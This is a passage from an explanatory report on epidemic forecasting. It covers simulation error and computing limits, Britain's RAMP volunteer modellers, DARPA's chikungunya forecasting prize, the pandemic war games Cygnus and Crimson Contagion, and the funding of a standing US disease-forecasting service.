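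Extra runs reduce only the error that comes from chance. If single runs typically differ from their average by 50%, and the modeller has set the epidemic's growth rate at 0.10 a day when it is really 0.12, averaging more runs reduces the error from the variation between runs but not the error from the wrong growth rate.

| Runs | Core-hours at 100 per run | Random error in the average | Error from the growth rate after 90 days |
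|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 5% | Six times too low |
| 1,000 | 100,000 | 1.6% | Six times too low |
| 10,000 | 1 million | 0.5% | Six times too low |

The modeller could instead try many growth rates. The results would show how wide the range of possible epidemics is, but only better data could narrow it. The same applies to the reporting rate, which takes a blood survey to measure.

Computing power limits how thoroughly a model can be fitted to data. Ideally a modeller would find every combination of parameters consistent with the data, but ten parameters with ten possible values each give ten billion combinations. The CityCOVID researchers judged a full search of this kind infeasible, so they reduced the number of parameters and used a method that concentrates on the promising combinations. A health department that wants to compare dozens of options every night has a similar problem,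 because each option requires many runs of the model.

One solution is to train a much smaller model to imitate the large one. Murgai and colleagues used a compartmental model in which a neural network sets the contact rate, and trained it on the output of an agent-based simulator. It produces a 90-day projection in 20 to 35 seconds on an ordinary processor. So far they have tested it on one simulated outbreak in a single, evenly mixed population. The test shows that a small model can imitate a large one with little computing power, but it also inherits any wrong assumptions in the large model.

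### Volunteers and a Pentagon prize

In March 2020, Britain had too few people to do epidemic modelling. Just over 20 academics attended the meetings of SPI-M, the committee that became SPI-M-O, and they had university jobs as well. Scientists in other fields offered to help, but *Getting the most out of maths* (Dangerfield, Abrahams and colleagues, 2022) describes how their many emails and draft papers put "huge pressure" on modellers who had no time to read them.

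The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, responded with Rapid Assistance in Modelling the Pandemic (RAMP). RAMP's *A call for assistance, addressed to the scientific modelling community* noted that simulations of individual people resemble programs used in traffic planning, financial markets and communications networks. About 2,000 individuals and teams replied, some 500 of them from outside universities. *The Royal Society RAMP modelling initiative* (Ackland, Panovska-Griffiths and colleagues, 2022) compares the respondents to "a volunteer army to supplement the professional regulars".

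The existing groups could take on only a small share of the volunteers. They received a little over 15 person-years of help, which was a lot for a committee of about twenty but comes to less than two working days for each offer of help. Some of the remaining volunteers built new models, including an agent-based model of the United Kingdom by physicists in Durham. Ackland and colleagues say that much of the daily work needed no background in epidemiology. Software engineers could speed up old code and check that it gave the same results when rerun. The Edinburgh team that reran CovidSim was part of this effort.

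Outsiders were also useful as reviewers. More than 100 people joined a group that assessed new studies for the government and its advisers, often within 24 to 48 hours. The most direct contribution to policy that Dangerfield and colleagues describe came from a working group on universities, which grew out of two sister schemes. Its members expected ministers to ask about reopening campuses, started work in autumn 2020, and had results ready for SAGE in January 2021. The group combined mathematicians from other fields with members of SPI-M, who knew what the government was likely to ask.

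Both accounts come from people who organised the schemes, and neither measures whether the help improved any decisions. The volunteers were available partly because lockdown had interrupted their normal work, so a government might attract fewer volunteers in an epidemic without a lockdown.

In 2014 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, offered outsiders cash prizes for forecasting chikungunya, a mosquito-borne disease that was then spreading through the Americas. Entrants predicted each country's cumulative cases, week by week, for up to six months (Del Valle, McMahon and colleagues, *Summary results of the 2014-2015 DARPA Chikungunya challenge*, 2018). Thirty-eight stayed until the final evaluation, and DARPA awarded six of them a total of $450,000, including $150,000 to the winner.

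The winning method was strikingly simple. If N is the total number of cases so far, it assumes in its basic form that

```
dN/dt = r·N·(1 − N/K)
```

where r is the early growth rate and K is the final total. New cases rise at first, peak when N reaches half of K, and then decline. With r at 0.5 a week and K at 10,000, the peak is 1,250 cases a week. The winners adjusted the values by hand for each country, moving sliders on a screen until the curve matched the reports. They also tried to explain the differences between countries by wealth, population density and shipping, without success. The runner-up fitted a similar curve in an Excel workbook.

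Del Valle and colleagues report that simple models seemed to do better than complex ones that included travel or demographic data. They suggest that a curve fitted to official counts reflects how officials count cases, whereas a detailed model of mosquitoes and people predicts infections that may go unrecorded. Their analysis was cursory, and the ranking did not measure accuracy alone, because 20 of the 100 points were for methods and documentation. The result also depends on the outbreak. Chikungunya had already peaked in some places, which makes K much easier to estimate. Curves that level off by design failed badly in the 2026 Ebola outbreak, when cases kept coming.

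The contest cost little for what it revealed, and some of the expertise stayed in the field. Jason Asher, a co-author of the paper, then worked for a defence contractor that supported the US health department. He later headed CDC's forecasting centre.

### What pandemic war games found

In a war game, participants make decisions and the organisers determine what happens as a result. War games are therefore poor at predicting epidemics, but they are a good way to find planning problems, such as two agencies each expecting the other to buy the masks.

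About 950 people took part in Britain's Exercise Cygnus over three days in October 2016. They played ministers and officials in the seventh week of a severe influenza pandemic. The official report concluded that the country's plans and capacity were insufficient for such an emergency. One worry was whether social care could cope if hospitals discharged patients early to free beds, as English hospitals did in March 2020.

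The exercise produced 22 detailed recommendations. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry heard that officials had completed only eight by the time Covid-19 arrived, partly because preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away. As part of the follow-up, officials had also drafted emergency legislation for an influenza pandemic, which became the basis of the Coronavirus Act 2020.

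Cygnus also left out the central question of March 2020, which was whether to stop the virus from spreading. Play began in week seven of the simulated pandemic, when the virus was already everywhere, so nobody had to make that decision. Following up on the exercise's findings would not have fixed this omission.

The American equivalent, Crimson Contagion, ended in August 2019, less than five months before the first reports from Wuhan. In its scenario, tourists brought a new influenza virus home from China, 110 million Americans fell ill and 586,000 died. A draft report that The New York Times later published described confusion over which federal agency was in charge. It also warned that the United States could not make enough protective equipment, and that the health department lacked the money and clear authority to lead. The White House told the newspaper that it had responded with an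 order to improve influenza vaccines, but that order did not increase the supply of masks. Although five months was too little time to build factories, the government could have settled which agency was in charge.

Britain held its next full national exercise, Pegasus, between September and November 2025. It was the country's largest pandemic exercise so far, and it covered the emergence and containment of a new disease, the main gap in Cygnus, as well as the later stages. In 2024 the Inquiry had recommended that governments hold such an exercise at least every three years, publishing the findings within three months and an action plan within six. The deadlines are sensible, because Cygnus had identified real weaknesses but Britain was slow to act on them. A public list of unfinished actions would have made the delay harder to overlook.

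Yarbrough (2026), in *UT Launches New Flu Forecasting Center With Support From CDC*, reports that the University of Texas at Austin will lead one of six influenza modelling centres under a five-year agreement with CDC. Lauren Ancel Meyers, whose group helped design Austin's alert stages, leads the centre with Spencer Fox of Northern Arizona University. Besides improving seasonal forecasts, the centre will simulate possible influenza pandemics, use "war gaming" to find the best responses, and collect those responses in a playbook.

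A computer can compare thousands of strategies, while a room of officials can try only a few, but the simulation assumes that every order is carried out perfectly. The playbook would be more reliable if the team also asked real hospital managers and school superintendents to carry out each step of the leading strategies in an exercise. The students who broke isolation at Illinois and the bed count that Austin had to correct show how much a strategy's results depend on such details.

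### A weather service for disease

"It's the same thing we do for weather, but for flu," Meyers says in Yarbrough's article. The US weather service began in the Army in 1870 and moved to a civilian department in 1891. In 1950 meteorologists ran the first successful computer forecasts on ENIAC, which the Army had paid for to calculate the paths of artillery shells. Weather forecasting is now a permanent civilian service with its own budget, while epidemic forecasting has a much smaller one.

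| American programme | Approximate yearly budget |
|---|---|
| CDC's forecasting centre (2023) | $50 million |
| Simulation for the nuclear weapons programme | $800 million |
| National Weather Service, without satellites | $1.3 billion |

Staffing has also been uncertain. In March 2025 the US health department announced it would cut about 2,400 jobs across CDC. The forecasting centre was still coordinating the Covid-19 hub and modelling Ebola in 2026, and CDC's agreements with the six influenza centres provide some stability for five years. Permanent status would not fully protect the centre either. The National Weather Service lost more than 500 staff in early 2025, though within months it had permission to hire about 450 people. Few voters or local officials would notice a missing influenza forecast, whereas they quickly notice a missing storm warning.

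The best argument for a standing disease service is that it is hard to build one during an emergency. The supercomputing consortium had to invent its procedures in a week, and RAMP had more volunteers than it could supervise. A permanent service could have data agreements, tested software and a list of trained reservists ready before the first case. It could practise every winter on influenza and publish its scores, as the hubs do. It could also work regularly with hospitals, so their managers would know how far to trust a forecast.

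The likely benefit is harder to establish, because no trial has shown that forecasts save hospitals money. In the surge-bed example, the useful forecast saved a hospital $300,000 each winter. If real forecasts saved as much at each of 170 hospitals, out of about 6,000 in the United States, they would cover the centre's $50 million. For now, the figure of 170 is only a target for the service to meet.

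Most of the extra money should probably go to measurement. Weather forecasting improved through better measurement as well as faster computers. Governments pay for satellites, radar and balloons that measure the atmosphere every day, whether or not a storm is coming. The nearest equivalents for disease are random infection surveys, wastewater sampling and prompt reports from hospitals. An epidemic forecasting service that bought computers and hired modellers but relied on the present records would lack these measurements, which are the more expensive part of weather forecasting.

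Even a well-funded epidemic forecasting service would not match weather forecasts at long range, because people can change the course of an epidemic, as Meyers notes, but not the weather.

### Could defence money pay for it?

Moving even a small part of the defence budget to CDC would require an act of Congress, so a president could not unilaterally shift money from tank simulators to epidemic models. American agencies may spend money only on the purposes Congress provided it for, and they cannot transfer it to another agency without legal authority. Congress lets the Pentagon move some money each year, but mainly between its own accounts and for unforeseen military needs.

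Agencies can pay each other for work, however, so CDC could use its own budget to hire Los Alamos to run a simulation. The Pentagon can also fund disease research that serves its own mission. Del Valle and colleagues justify the chikungunya contest partly by the need to protect soldiers and the civilians around them. That reasoning could support much work on influenza or Ebola, since troops live in crowded quarters and serve abroad, but it would be a weaker basis for forecasting admissions at a U.S. children's hospital.

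Some obstacles would remain even if Congress moved the money. Brase and colleagues say researchers would have started sooner if permission to use the government's supercomputers had already been in place. Scientists on classified projects cannot simply take their code and machines to a university. Public forecasts also need methods that outsiders can inspect, as the argument over CovidSim's code showed.

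Getting data would be the hardest part, because neither CDC nor the Pentagon can order every state and hospital to supply whatever a modeller needs. A federal requirement for American hospitals to report their Covid-19 and influenza admissions expired at the end of April 2024. Reporting was voluntary for the next six months, then became compulsory again in November through a rule tied to payments from Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people.
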